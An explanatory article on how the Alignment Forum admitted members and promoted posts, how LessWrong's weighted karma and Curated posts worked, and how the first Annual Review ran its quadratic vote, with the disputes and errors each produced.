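# How Alignment Forum curation, karma and the LessWrong Annual Review worked, 2018 to 2025

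## The Alignment Forum and how writing got onto it

The Alignment Forum is a website for research on AI alignment, the problem of making very capable AI systems act in line with human values. The team behind LessWrong, a public discussion site for rationality, AI and related subjects, launched it in October 2018 and has run it since. Everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, and alignment writing could be recognised in four ways across the two sites. AF members, a vetted group of researchers, and the site's administrators promoted LessWrong posts and comments to the Forum. Users voted on posts and comments, and the karma of each was the weighted sum of its votes. LessWrong's moderators marked a few posts as Curated and emailed them to subscribers. Every year since 2019, LessWrong users have also nominated, reviewed and voted on older posts in the Annual Review, which is run by Lightcone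 Infrastructure, the organisation behind both sites, to identify the best writing on them.

Promotion settled whether a researcher who read only the Forum would see a piece at all.

### A forum instead of a journal

The Forum replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a narrower site that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, had built for highly technical discussion. The EA Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum* dates the older site to about 2015. Many of its researchers later began posting on LessWrong instead. In the thread *Meta IAFF vs LessWrong*, one of them objected that LessWrong had no way to show only the alignment posts, so catching up after a period of work meant searching through a long list of irrelevant ones. Another said they had stayed off the old site because they thought it was for "pages of equations".

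The two teams spent several months discussing a replacement built on LessWrong's code. Arnold (2018) opened a closed beta on 10 July with *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, which gave the reasons for the change. The old site was hard to maintain and hard for new researchers to join. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners, was also only one approach to alignment, and people working on other approaches needed to join the same conversation. Arnold wrote that a "semi-private forum" would best meet some of the field's needs. During the beta, a few administrators invited the members, and only administrators could tag a LessWrong comment to appear on the Forum.

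The Alignment Forum officially launched on 29 October 2018. Habryka wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that members could now promote posts and comments too, and that the team had imported the old forum's content and would close the old site within weeks.

In the AI Alignment Forum's launch FAQ, the team wrote that two decades earlier it might have invested in a journal or conference. It thought an online forum could offer faster and more comprehensive peer review, and so a better chance of forming good standards in a young field. In the team's view, the company blogs and discussion sites of the time did not give the 50 to 100 people working on alignment a place to talk to each other, and where discussion did happen, it was unclear what background readers needed. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon*, proposed a peer-reviewed journal for the field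 partly because forums generally gain their speed at the expense of "quality certification and institutional legitimacy". The Forum relied on votes and promotions in place of that certification.

The team surveyed the people it had invited to the beta, and 34 replied. They rated how often they wanted to see eight kinds of writing, from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts), assuming one post a day. New theory in the style of MIRI or of CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, scored highest, averaging 4.4. New machine-learning research like that of OpenAI's and DeepMind's safety teams averaged 4.2, informal discussion of research methods and assumptions 4.1, and clearer explanations of existing work 3.7. Typical forecasting of artificial general intelligence and clever technical ideas unrelated to alignment tied for last at 2.2. Because the sample was small and the team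 had chosen it, the scores are evidence of what the first users wanted to read, not of what the wider field valued.

### How a post crossed from LessWrong

The two sites share a codebase and a database, and an account on one works on the other. Whatever a member posts on the Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, where anyone can comment on it. The team calls this crossposting. The beta invitees did not mind the arrangement much. Asked whether it would lead them to contribute less or more, they averaged 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 3 meant no difference, and only one answered below 3.

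Someone had to promote a LessWrong post or comment for it to appear on the AI Alignment Forum. Any Forum member could do this, under rules that the team restated in the Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021). The author kept full ownership of the promoted work and could reply on the Forum to every comment on it, even without being a member. A first promotion also let the author start voting on Forum content and earning AF karma, which was separate from ordinary karma.

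In the spring of 2021, a researcher who was not a member of the Alignment Forum could publish a post on LessWrong, where anyone could immediately read it, vote on it and reply. For the post to appear on the Forum as well, a member or administrator had to find it, judge it suitable and promote it. The author could then join the discussion on either site. If nobody promoted the post within a day, the author could message the administrators through the site's chat button and expect a yes or no within 24 hours. Few authors knew this, and the administrator who recommended it was handling only one or two such requests a month. An author whose work members often promoted, and who gathered enough karma from them, was automatically suggested to the moderators as a candidate for membership.

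By mid-2021 the Forum held about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments from several hundred people, several times the number of members. Most users with posts on the Forum were not members, so promotion was a major route onto it.

However, few people promoted posts or comments to the Forum. In the comments on a public complaint, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), one member said they had occasionally promoted a comment but never anyone else's post, and was surprised to hear that members were supposed to be curators. An administrator replied that the activity was "very heavy-tailed", with a few users doing almost all of it. At one stage only eight moderators and administrators could move a post to the Forum, and other members could only suggest one. Readers could therefore infer that at least one trusted person thought a post on the Forum belonged there,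 but they could infer very little from a post's absence, since perhaps nobody with the power to promote it had looked at it.

### Who became a member

The team put membership at about 50 to 100 in both 2018 and 2021. The members were researchers at MIRI, CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the funder Open Philanthropy and similar organisations, and their collaborators. At launch the team was talking to CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI about taking on a moderator from each who could invite people, since insiders would know the field better than the site's designers. People could also apply through a short form.

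In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a thread from about 2019, an administrator described a transition period in which nobody had paid active attention to promoting work or adding users. The administrator meant to read a candidate's comments on Forum posts and ask, "would I reliably promote content like this?", but said it was hard to put into words what made a comment helpful or insightful. A candidate could also get in through alignment work that the administrator knew and thought was good, or by attending an event whose attendees the team wanted as members. Ahead of a blogging day at a MIRI summer programme, the administrator had gone through the old applications and approved three or four people.

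In the 2021 FAQ, the team told people who worked on alignment professionally and expected to become members, "Maybe but not definitely!" It added that an offer was likely only after several existing members were excited to see a person's work. The bar was high because members could post without review and could also put anyone else's writing in front of the whole Forum. The team wanted to trust people's judgement of others' work before giving them that power.

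### The dispute over closed membership

In a comment on the beta announcement, one LessWrong user complained of "even more explicit status stratification", now that approved people had a special mark and a special vote. A doctoral student in machine-learning interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, made a fuller case against the arrangement in 2021. The student's account, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, describes applying twice in 2020 and again by April 2021 without ever receiving an answer. Meanwhile, the student was writing a long review of interpretability papers with Owen Shen, who was a member. Shen posted it in April 2021 and had to handle all the comments on the Forum because the student could not reply there. The student learned only then, about six months after first applying, that the usual way in was to post on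 LessWrong and wait for the team to notice.

Besides the delay, the student objected that a closed forum shut out people who would have contributed well. The student also argued that academics who already considered concern about advanced AI a fringe belief would take the field less seriously if its main forum was closed to them. Finally, the student thought it odd to make people go through a site about rationality to join one about AI safety, since the two communities were not the same and LessWrong had public controversies of its own.

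An administrator apologized and explained that the form was more a way of submitting information than an application, and that the team consulted it when it next sent out invitations. The student couldn't reply because of a bug. The software let a promoted post's main author reply but had left out co-authors. But the administrator defended the closed membership. When the team was designing the Forum, almost all the researchers it consulted said they would not take part in an open one, given the quality of open forums elsewhere on the internet. For them, the filter provided nearly all of the site's value. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed to gather enough regular users, and the tie to LessWrong, which many of these researchers already read, solved that problem. The administrator accepted that the association with LessWrong carried some risk to the field's reputation but thought the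 benefits outweighed it.

Much of the argument was about what to compare the Forum with. The administrator compared membership to a seat on a conference committee or a journal's editorial board, which is at least as hard to get and no more transparent. In this comparison, getting a post onto the Forum was like submitting a paper, but easier. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, doubted that academics would see it that way, because anyone can submit to a journal but only members could submit to the Forum. He also thought few visitors would guess that posting on LessWrong counted as a submission, and some members had not known it either.

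The comparison with editors seems right about the power to promote, and it explains why the team would not let in every competent researcher. But it does not answer the student's more modest complaint that an outsider could only post and hope. Someone who had helped design the Forum conceded this in the same thread. They said the plan had been to keep standards very high, and therefore opaque, while making membership matter as little as possible, but the second part was "not working very well at all".

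The obvious remedies had drawbacks. Trial memberships would take moderators' time and anger people who lost their access. An ordinary submission queue would hide a post from readers for days, and its author might spend dozens of hours writing it only to have it rejected. The administrator estimated that giving feedback on every piece would occupy two or three people full time. The student replied that no answer must anger people more than a short one, and suggested giving a one-sentence explanation on request. By the end of the exchange, the administrator was sketching a queue with a decision within three business days.

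### The queue of August 2021 and what followed

The system that opened in August 2021 followed that sketch closely. A non-member could now write a post or comment on the Forum. It entered a review queue and also appeared immediately on LessWrong, where it stayed whatever the outcome. In *AF Non Member Submission Success*, the message shown after submission, Bloom told authors they could follow their pending submissions on their profile page. The administrators promised a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. While deciding, they could watch how LessWrong readers responded. If several members were already discussing a post there, it probably suited the Forum.

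Publishing submissions on LessWrong straight away spared writers the worst part of an ordinary queue, which was waiting days to hear anything. The change also let outsiders ask for their work to be included on the Alignment Forum and entitled them to an answer. Membership remained as selective as before, and the team still published no criteria for it beyond "lots of great AI Alignment content" and the enthusiasm of existing members.

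In the 2021 FAQ, the team also said that an independent board oversees major decisions about the Forum, and that it includes representatives of the major alignment organisations and some independent members. The team did not name the members there or say how it chose them.

There is no documented change to the membership rules, the board or the queue from 2022 to 2025. The AI Alignment Forum's About page still has its 2021 text, including the figure of 50 to 100 members, and the notice that the forum shows to non-members still gives the three-day rule. Readers had pointed out under the FAQ that its reading list was badly out of date, and a member of the team had agreed but not updated it. The unchanged text is weak evidence that practice stayed the same, since the membership could have grown or the board could have stopped meeting without anyone editing the page.

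By 2025 the team was not especially attached to keeping the Forum as it was. It had at one point raised the idea of renaming it, starting a broader one or shutting it down. Around August 2025, in a discussion on *Leon Lang's Shortform*, a page of short notes, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed an AI-only version of the site where anyone could post. Habryka replied that something like it might make sense one day and that he was "not super enthused" with the current setup. Lightcone Infrastructure still listed the Alignment Forum among its projects in its fundraising appeal that December.

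## Karma and moderators' selection of Curated posts

Once a post was on either site, its karma affected how long people kept seeing it. LessWrong's homepage orders recent posts by a formula, borrowed from the technology site Hacker News, that balances a post's age against its karma. In LessWrong's FAQ, the team asks people to upvote what they want to see more of, downvote what they want to see less of, and judge the post or comment itself rather than its author. A high score therefore means that voters wanted more writing of that kind, not necessarily that they thought the post was correct. In 2022 the team began testing a separate vote for agreement, but only on comments.

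### How much a vote counts

Users can vote up or down, casting a weak vote with one click or a strong vote by holding the button down (on a phone, by tapping twice). The size of either vote depends on the voter's karma, on a scale that jimrandomh and others set out on LessWrong's page about vote strength. Each row applies until the voter's karma reaches the next one.

| Voter's karma | Weak vote | Strong vote |
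|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The weight of a user's strong vote grows roughly with the logarithm of their karma, gaining about one point each time their karma doubles. It rises from 3 at 100 karma to 13 at 100,000, which is about ten doublings.

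If ten new users each give a post a weak upvote, they add 10 points in total. A user with 25,000 karma can add the same amount with one strong upvote, cast by holding the button down, or cancel all ten votes with one strong downvote. That user's weak vote, cast with a single click, is worth 2 points. A strong upvote from a user with 100 karma adds 3 points, which is more than anyone's weak vote.

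Influence therefore depends a good deal on how often people use strong votes, and the site leaves them to restrain themselves. In a discussion under LessWrong's vote-strength page, one user reviewed six weeks of their own votes and found they had voted strongly on less than 1–2% of comments and somewhere between 5% and 25% of posts. They also said they often used strong votes in community controversies, though none had come up in those six weeks. If others behave the same way, vote weights matter most when people disagree about the site's own norms.

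The LessWrong team introduced strong votes in mid-2018. On the test server, weak votes ranged from 1 to 3 points and strong votes from 1 to 15. At first, every comment started with a strong upvote from its author. One user complained that most comments get few other votes, so a typical score reflected who had written the comment more than what anyone thought of it. The team then switched comments to a weak upvote from the author (*LW Update 2018-07-01*, 2018) but kept the strong one for posts. On the current scale, a new post by someone with 25,000 karma therefore starts at 10 points, and a newcomer's starts at 1. In February 2020 the team capped weak votes at 2 points. Until then, a weak vote from a user with 25,000 karma was worth 3.

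### Two scores for the same post

A post on the Alignment Forum has an AF karma score in addition to its ordinary karma. The team explained in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that a separate total would "more closely represent what technical researchers think about a given topic". AF karma counts votes only from AF members and from non-members who gained a vote when someone promoted their work. Their votes on crossposted items on LessWrong change both scores, while anyone else's vote changes only the ordinary one. Readers on the Forum see only AF karma. Readers on LessWrong see both scores, with AF karma in smaller type beside an omega symbol.

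A person's vote also seems to count differently toward the two scores. When the AI Alignment Forum launched, the team told a questioner that people whose work had been promoted could vote on Forum content "with your AF karma". This implies that the strength of an AF vote depends on the voter's AF karma, not their ordinary karma. If the scale in the table applies to both totals, a user with 25,000 ordinary karma and 500 AF karma who strongly upvotes a Forum post would add 10 points to its LessWrong score and 5 to its AF score. A user with the same ordinary karma but no promoted work would add 10 points to the LessWrong score and none to the AF score. A longstanding LessWrong writer who had a comment promoted to the Forum for the first time last week would have an AF vote worth one point.

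A post's AF score will usually be lower than its LessWrong score, even if researchers liked the post as much as everyone else did, because fewer people can vote and many of them vote with less weight. It makes more sense to compare a post's AF karma with that of other Forum posts than with its LessWrong score.

For a time, the number of voters was also misleading. *Vote counting bug* reported that the vote count on its author's recent Forum post was the number of votes the post had received on LessWrong. Dividing the AF score by that count would have given a meaningless average.

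### What the total leaves out

Because votes differ in size, a score does not show how many people voted. During the 2018 trial, one user said that a score of 100 already seemed to represent anywhere from 20 to 50 people, and that larger votes would widen the range. The team replied that it did not want writers to aim for as many voters as possible, because that incentive rewarded clickbait elsewhere on the internet. It did add a vote count, which appears when a reader hovers over the score.

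Knowing the number of votes helps somewhat. If a post has 40 points from 12 votes, some of them must have been strong, because 12 weak votes can give at most 24. But 16 points from 8 votes could mean that eight established users all mildly approved, or that four users with 1,000 karma strongly upvoted the post and four others with the same karma weakly downvoted it. A developer had briefly displayed the number of each type of vote and found the downvotes upsetting to see, so the team left the breakdown out. One user in the discussion of *LW Update 2018-07-01* would have strongly preferred to see it. This user thought a comment with 40 upvotes and 40 downvotes was valuable because people cared about it, whereas one that a hundred people had read without voting was just boring.

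People also don't vote independently of one another. Several users in the same discussion said they looked at the current score and voted to move it towards the one they thought the post deserved. One said that if two comments both deserved about 10 points, but one had 10 and the other had 18, they might strongly downvote the second and not vote on the first. Another user objected that this made the result depend on the order in which people voted, and that a vote should express an opinion of the post, not of other people's votes. The reply was that if everyone ignored the current score, the total would reflect a post's readership as much as its quality, so a fairly good post that many people read would beat an excellent one that few did. The user who had objected then came to think that voting towards a target score might carry more information.

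I'd expect both effects to be real, but neither side had measured them.

### The dispute over weighted votes

According to LessWrong's FAQ, the team weights votes so that a newcomer has less say than someone the community already respects and trusts. In the LessWrong discussion of vote strength, a user recalled that weighting was also meant to stop a surge of new users from swamping the site and its culture.

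This reasoning depends on karma being a fair measure of trust, and in July 2018 the team had doubts about that. People upvote much more readily than they downvote, so anyone who comments often enough will "grind karma" even if the comments are mediocre. The team was particularly worried about superficial criticism, which it saw as a reliable way to gain control over the site. It suggested counting each downvote two or three times against the author's total, without changing the comment's own score. One user replied that they had almost not joined because the community seemed cold, and that harsher penalties would drive people like them away. Others suggested letting karma decay, so that people who had been active years ago would not keep their full weight. The FAQ still defines a user's karma as the sum of the karma on everything they wrote, which rewards persistence as well as quality.

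A strong vote can also reveal who cast it. If a comment in a quiet exchange between two people suddenly loses 11 points, very few users could have cast the vote. When a user raised this in 2018, a developer answered that after two weeks of strong votes they generally could not tell who was voting on what. The user was still concerned, said that having a heavy vote made them more reluctant to use it, and suggested capping everyone's strong vote at around 5. The developers had also considered attaching names to strong upvotes, or making all votes public. The problem is probably worse in technical threads with few readers, which make up much of the Alignment Forum, than on a popular post that gets dozens of votes at once.

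The most sweeping criticism came in March 2021 from the user Czynski, in *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* (roughly, "weighted voting must be destroyed"). Czynski argued that status distorts people's judgement in ways they can't fully correct for, and that weighted votes make the distortion worse. In Czynski's view, well-known writers were overrepresented on the front page and at the top of comment sections. Readers could hide the scores, but Czynski guessed that only about 5% did, and thought hiding them helped little because each reader still assumed that everyone else could see them. This led to a shared belief that the well-known writers were right, whether or not they were. Asked why weighting in particular was to blame, Czynski answered that it extended respected people's influence from what they wrote to everything they voted for.

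The mildest remedy Czynski listed was to keep displaying weighted scores but sort posts and comments by unweighted ones. Another was to stop counting karma from comments towards a user's voting power, which would also have dealt with much of the grinding that worried the team in 2018. The most drastic was to abolish votes on comments and show comments in random order.

A member of the LessWrong team replied that they did not want "most people on the internet to have an equal vote here". They described weighted karma as a bet that the site's culture was healthy, and thought the bet was going fairly well. They said that there was little internal politicking and that new writers kept arriving, earning a reputation and shaping the site, among them the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Daniel Kokotajlo. They also called *Embedded Agency*, a series on alignment theory by Scott Garrabrant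 and Abram Demski of MIRI, the best thing on the new LessWrong, and said the site's audience had helped get it written in an accessible form. Czynski still saw almost nothing of value on the site that was less than five years old.

These examples show that newcomers could rise under weighted voting, but not how many good writers the system overlooked, since they include only people who had succeeded with the existing voters. Another commenter said Czynski would need to show either that posts approved by insiders were crowding out more valuable ones from outside, or that users with high karma had worse judgement than the rest. If high-karma users had better judgement, as one would expect, weighting could improve the rankings even if it encouraged some deference. Someone else asked for a few good posts by little-known users that had strangely low scores. That was a fair test, and nobody provided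 a list, although such posts would be hard to find because few people had seen them.

A user who believed they had been the first to propose weighted voting on LessWrong partly agreed with Czynski. They called its effect on status "a big downside", though not necessarily one that outweighed the benefits, and were embarrassed not to have foreseen it. They said that if they were starting a new forum, they would try having no votes and controlling quality through an application process. Another user replied that they would probably never have joined a site that required an application.

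The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, uses the same scale, according to its *Vote strength* page, and its users have had the same argument. *Revisiting the karma system*, a post there, argues that weighting lets a fairly small number of people decide which threads are most visible, and that it inflates scores over time. Scores inflate because users' votes count for more as their karma grows. If twenty users with 1,000 karma each strongly upvote a post, they add 120 points. Once they have all reached 10,000 karma, their strong upvotes add 180. An older post can therefore have a lower score than a recent one even if its first readers liked it just as much.

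### Curated posts

Both votes and moderators' decisions affected which posts readers saw. LessWrong's moderators, who are the site's core team and a few others, review and sort every new post. A Frontpage post has to be timeless and broadly relevant to the site's main interests, and it has to aim to explain rather than persuade. Other posts, except spam, remain Personal blogposts, which can be about anything, including divisive topics and the community itself. The homepage's list of recent posts leaves out Personal blogposts unless the reader ticks a box.

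The moderators pick about three Frontpage posts a week to be Curated. According to LessWrong's FAQ, they choose posts that seem "especially well-written, insightful, instructive, or otherwise important". A Curated post gets a star next to its title. The three most recent also appear in their own section on the homepage, where each typically stays for about a week. The site also emails every Curated post to a mailing list, which had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Typically, over half of them opened the email.

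At that rate the moderators curate around 150 posts a year. A post can meet the criteria by explaining a known idea clearly, even without a new result. The Frontpage requirement rules out some alignment writing regardless of its quality or karma. For example, a response to the week's news about an AI company would not be timeless, and an essay urging researchers to support a particular policy would be trying to persuade.

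Curation and promotion to the Alignment Forum are separate decisions, and an alignment post can receive either, both or neither. AF members promote posts and comments to show them to alignment researchers. Only LessWrong's moderators can curate, and they curate only posts, which are emailed to a general readership many times larger than the Forum's membership. The LessWrong team also administers the Forum, so the people making the two decisions overlap, and a post that is both promoted and curated has not necessarily been chosen by two independent groups.

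Curation probably also raises a post's karma, since thousands of extra people open the email and some of them vote. A Curated post's final score is then partly a result of the moderators' choice, so it isn't independent evidence that they chose well.

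## The first Annual Review and its quadratic ballot

In the Annual Review, users judged posts a year or more after publication. LessWrong's team ran the first one from November 2019 to January 2020, on posts from 2018. Until then, authors' main rewards were karma, comments and citations, and the team thought karma and comments encouraged clickbait and controversy. A carefully argued post often drew few comments because readers found little in it to criticise. Some of the most useful posts had started as thinking out loud, and their authors had little reason to tidy them up.

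The team wanted to give authors better long-term incentives and feedback, to collect the best writing of 2018 in an online series and a book, and to establish what the community thought of its controversial posts. Karma was little help with the last goal. A team member explained in the comments on *2018 Review*, the post that announced the results, that some posts had high karma because everyone agreed they were true and important, and others because they were exciting hypotheses. Only the comments of a vocal minority gave any sign of which kind a post was.

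### Nominations and reviews

Users with at least 1,000 karma could nominate posts, and a post needed two nominations to advance. When nominations closed on 1 December, 34 people had made 204 nominations of 98 posts, according to *LW Team Updates* (2019). Of these posts, 74 had passed the threshold, and one more joined them before the vote. The team's February 2020 retrospective, *Reviewing the Review*, calls this simple filter a key factor in identifying the best posts, because it kept only those that at least some people had used and were willing to endorse. "Arbital Postmortem", the 2018 post with the most karma, was not in the Review.

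Anyone could then write reviews, whatever their karma. The team had planned to end this phase on 31 December but kept it open until voting closed on 19 January 2020. Nominated authors could opt out, and none did. The voting page displayed the opening of each review beside the post, so voters could see criticism as they decided how to vote. One review the organisers singled out was Vanessa Kosoy's of "Realism about Rationality", a post that argued against expecting a clean mathematical theory of rationality. Kosoy condensed a long argument from the original comments so that a voter could read it in a few minutes.

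Partway through January, 32 people had written 82 reviews, including 24 of their own posts. One user, commenting on *Please Critique Things for the Review!*, called this a puzzling shortage. A team member disagreed, arguing that only about 130 of the 430 users with 1,000 karma visited in a given week, so about 20–25% of the active ones had written a review.

Other users explained why they held back. Reviewing felt like work, and many of the posts mostly explained one or two big ideas, so a reviewer without the underlying evidence had to accept the theory or challenge all of it. One person had not voted either, because they no longer remembered most of the posts and did not want to reread them. They suggested that the editors give karma at least as much weight as the vote. An organiser replied that people could vote weakly where they were unsure. Another user refused to take part because they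 thought readers should assess ideas for themselves rather than trust curators.

### The price of a vote

The team had first planned to have voters rate each post from 1 to 10. Late in 2019 Ben Pace, a member of the team, proposed quadratic voting instead and asked readers of *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* to say where it would fail. Each voter would have 500 points to spend. The first vote on a post costs 1 point, the second costs 2 and the nth costs n, so the price of n votes is

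1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

In Pace's example, a voter casts 5 votes for post A, 8 for post B and 1 for post C. These use 15, 36 and 1 points, 52 in total. Votes against a post used the same number of points as votes for it. A voter could cast at most 31 votes on a single post, which used 496 points.

If every vote took the same number of points, a voter would do best to spend them all on their favourite post. On this ballot, the voter in the example would spend 9 points on a ninth vote for B but only 2 on a second vote for C. A sensible voter stops adding votes to a post when the next one is no longer worth the points. Because the points needed for each extra vote rise in equal steps, the votes end up roughly proportional to how much the voter values each post. A commenter calculated that if the points needed for the nth vote rose with n² instead, someone who valued one post four times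 as highly as another would give it only twice as many votes.

This assumes that each extra vote for a post does about the same amount of good. Another commenter doubted it, because the votes would help decide which posts went into the book. If a post was certain to get in, its admirers would have no reason to give it more votes and would spend their points elsewhere, so the best-liked post could end up underrated. The commenter's example was *Embedded Agency*, the series from MIRI. The opening post of that series still came first, though voters saving their points for other posts may have narrowed its margin.

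The scheme was also laborious. Pace could vote on all 75 posts in about 20 minutes, but a colleague needed about two hours. The team therefore added a simpler first stage in which voters rated posts. *Voting Phase UI* (Raemon, 2019) described a scale from −1 to 3, and the five steps on the final ballot were No, Neutral, Good, Important and Crucial. The scale had only one negative step because the team, when trying out voting systems, found few posts that anyone would want to mark down heavily. Software converted the ratings into quadratic votes, which the voter could leave alone or adjust. Only the differences between ratings mattered, so rating every post Crucial had the same effect as rating every post Good. Because the software assigned only whole votes, it usually used 80–90% of the budget and left the rest for the voter to assign by hand.

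One voter gave "Realism about Rationality" a score of −30, which used 465 points. A reader wondered whether this person had only clicked No on one post and the software had inflated that vote to use up the budget. A developer answered that the team had foreseen this and capped the conversion so that a lone No could become −6 at most, which means the voter must have chosen −30 deliberately.

### The result and its errors

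Of the 430 eligible users, 59 voted. This was only 14%, but nearly half the number who visited the site in a typical week. In total, 39 people wrote 120 reviews. Pace's *2018 Review* listed "Embedded Agents" by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant first, with 209 points. "The Rocket Alignment Problem" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, was second with 183, and his "Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization" was third with 133. "Arguments about fast takeoff" by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was fourth with 98.

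Most posts received votes from 10 to 20 people, with a median of 17. Two or three people with moderately strong views, or one with a very strong view, could change a post's score by 10 to 15 points, enough to move it about ten places. The difference between 42nd and 43rd place was therefore not meaningful. Pace considered the ranking good to about ten places and thought it very unlikely that the posts at the very top belonged much lower. "Embedded Agents", for example, would still have led by 9 points without its largest single vote, which was 17.

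For roughly the first half of the voting period, the ballot mistakenly listed posts in the same order for everyone, starting with those that had the fewest nominations. About 15–30% more people voted on the first 15 or so posts than on those elsewhere in the list. After a user pointed out the likely bias, the team gave each voter a random order.

The other mistake made votes against posts use too few points. The software's formula was off by one for negative numbers, as happens when they are put straight into n(n + 1)/2. With that formula, a vote of −3 uses 3 points instead of 6, and a vote of −1 uses none. Under the correct formula, 18 people had exceeded their points limit, so the team weakened each of their negative votes by one and left everyone else's unchanged. A few posts moved by one place, and fewer moved by two or three.

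The team also threw out one ballot on which somebody had spent 10,000 points. The page showed the total in red once it passed 500 but did not stop people from spending more. The team had meant to scale down any ballot that was slightly over budget, but scaling this one down would have reduced most of its votes to zero, and nobody could tell what the voter would have wanted instead. The team threw it out without knowing who had cast it or which posts this would affect.

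### Comparing the vote with karma

The results came with a spreadsheet of votes and karma, and a reader calculated a correlation of 0.355 between a post's karma and its vote total in the Review. Without one outlier, "Affordance Widths", the correlation was 0.425. A straight-line prediction from karma therefore accounts for about 13% of the variation in the totals, or 18% without the outlier.

The two measures agreed somewhat, but sorting posts by karma would not have reproduced the Review's results. It is harder to say which was the better measure of quality. Some agreement was inevitable, because many of the same people voted both times and were more likely to have read the posts that karma had kept on the homepage. Some disagreement was also inevitable, because votes from about 17 people are noisy and the comparison covers only posts that had passed the nomination stage, which leaves out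 most of the site's weak posts. The site had also changed its karma system in the middle of 2018, so posts from the start and end of the year earned their scores under different rules.

One reader noticed that the relationship looked fairly steady up to about 150 karma and then disappeared. They took this as weak evidence that very popular posts attract upvotes because they are already popular. A team member suggested another cause, that every vote before June 2018 had counted at the voter's full strength. The spreadsheet didn't contain enough information to decide between these explanations.

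"Affordance Widths" also exposed a problem with the Review's ballot, which combined every consideration into one number. The organisers thought the essay's final score of −140 had much more to do with its unpopular author than with its content. One person who had voted heavily against it agreed. They thought its argument was merely mediocre, but had understood the question to be whether the essay belonged in a collection of the year's best writing. An organiser replied that this was a fair reading of the ballot.

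The same organiser worried more generally that people had ranked posts by prestige, even if prestige on LessWrong mostly followed truth and usefulness. "Local Validity" finished third although the organisers thought some of its claims lacked justification, and nobody had tested the empirical ones. The team had considered asking voters to rate each post's usefulness and reasoning separately. Raemon expected voters to conflate the two, and a team member who rated posts on both nearly always gave a post almost the same score for each.

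### Could voters game it?

Before the vote, the voting theorist Jameson Quinn was "very skeptical" of Pace's plan. The mathematical case for quadratic voting assumes that people vote strategically and independently. Quinn thought that people mostly vote honestly unless there are factions, that factions coordinate, and that quadratic voting resists coordination no better than other methods and perhaps worse. He also thought that attempts to fix quadratic voting tend to create two problems for each one they solve. He was about 70% confident in each of these points and put the chance that the plan was a bad idea at about 50%.

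Two voters can save points by trading votes. Suppose each wants to give a different post 10 votes. Alone, each uses 55 points. If they agree to give both posts 5 votes each, both posts still get 10, but each voter uses only 30 points. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) used approximations to study collusion and found that it typically makes the method less efficient, though only slightly in plausible cases. That result is only mildly reassuring here, because the paper analysed collective decisions rather than a ranking of 75 essays by 59 people. The organisers knew who the voters were and had fixed the list of posts, so nobody could vote with fake accounts or strategically add posts to the ballot. There is no sign that anyone traded votes.

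Quinn later softened after trying to design something better, and called the Review "nearly the ideal use case" for quadratic voting because its voters were engaged and nerdy, mostly respected one another and were not very factional. Quinn still suggested letting people submit simple ratings if they preferred, and the team's five-step first stage came out of that discussion.

After the results came out, voters found a trick that a voter could use alone. Lowering every vote by one, including those at zero, keeps the gaps between posts the same but may use fewer points. A commenter gave the example of 50 posts, five of which get 10 votes each. They calculated that the trick saved 50 points out of 500, but they had assumed that n votes use n² points. Under the actual rules, lowering a post from n votes to n − 1 saves n points, and lowering a post from zero to −1 uses 1 point. For a voter with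 no negative votes, the trick therefore saves points only if their votes add up to more than the number of posts they left at zero.

| Ballot | Original cost | Cost after lowering every vote by one | Same, with −1 free by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 posts at 10 votes | 275 | 270 | 225 |
| 5 of 75 posts at 10 votes | 275 | 295 | 225 |
| 18 of 75 posts at 6 votes | 378 | 327 | 270 |

In the commenter's example the true saving is 5 points, but on the Review's list of 75 posts that voter would have used 20 more points with the trick than without it. The trick worked better for people who spread their votes widely. About 71% of all votes were neutral, and positive votes outnumbered negative ones by nearly five to one, so a typical voter supported about 18 posts. If such a voter gave each of those posts 6 votes, the trick would have saved 51 points, enough for about eight more votes.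 That could move a post a few places in the middle of the ranking. The mistake with negative votes made the trick much more valuable than it should have been, until the team corrected the ballots that had overspent.

Authors also had an incentive to vote down everyone else's posts, since they could not vote for their own. One voter admitted to subtracting 2 from every vote the software suggested, and doubted that anyone else had done so. The average vote was well above zero, so most people probably had not.

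The proposed remedy was to shift each ballot automatically so that its votes averaged zero. A member of the team hesitated because they wanted a negative vote to mean that the voter disliked the post. In a later discussion, *Do you want quadratic voting in the final voting phase*, one user argued that the incentive to put −1 on everything one dislikes is desirable if the aim is to find posts with broad but mild support rather than polarising ones.

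### Whether general readers could judge alignment research

Before the vote, Pace had raised the problem that many LessWrong users had no direct interest in alignment posts and could not tell which were good. Pace was not very worried about the Review missing some good ones, and hoped to make separate books of the main alignment series. Pace also thought that the best alignment writing contained insights useful to general readers, and that people who could not assess a post themselves could reasonably rely on those they trusted, giving as examples Christiano, Demski and the longstanding LessWrong writer Wei Dai.

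General readers did not neglect AI. Posts about it made up 20 of the 75 on the ballot (27%) and 6 of the top 16 (38%), including three of the top four. However, if voters took their opinions from a few respected researchers, as Pace allowed they might, 17 votes could represent far fewer than 17 independent judgements. Christiano and Demski had both written posts on the ballot.

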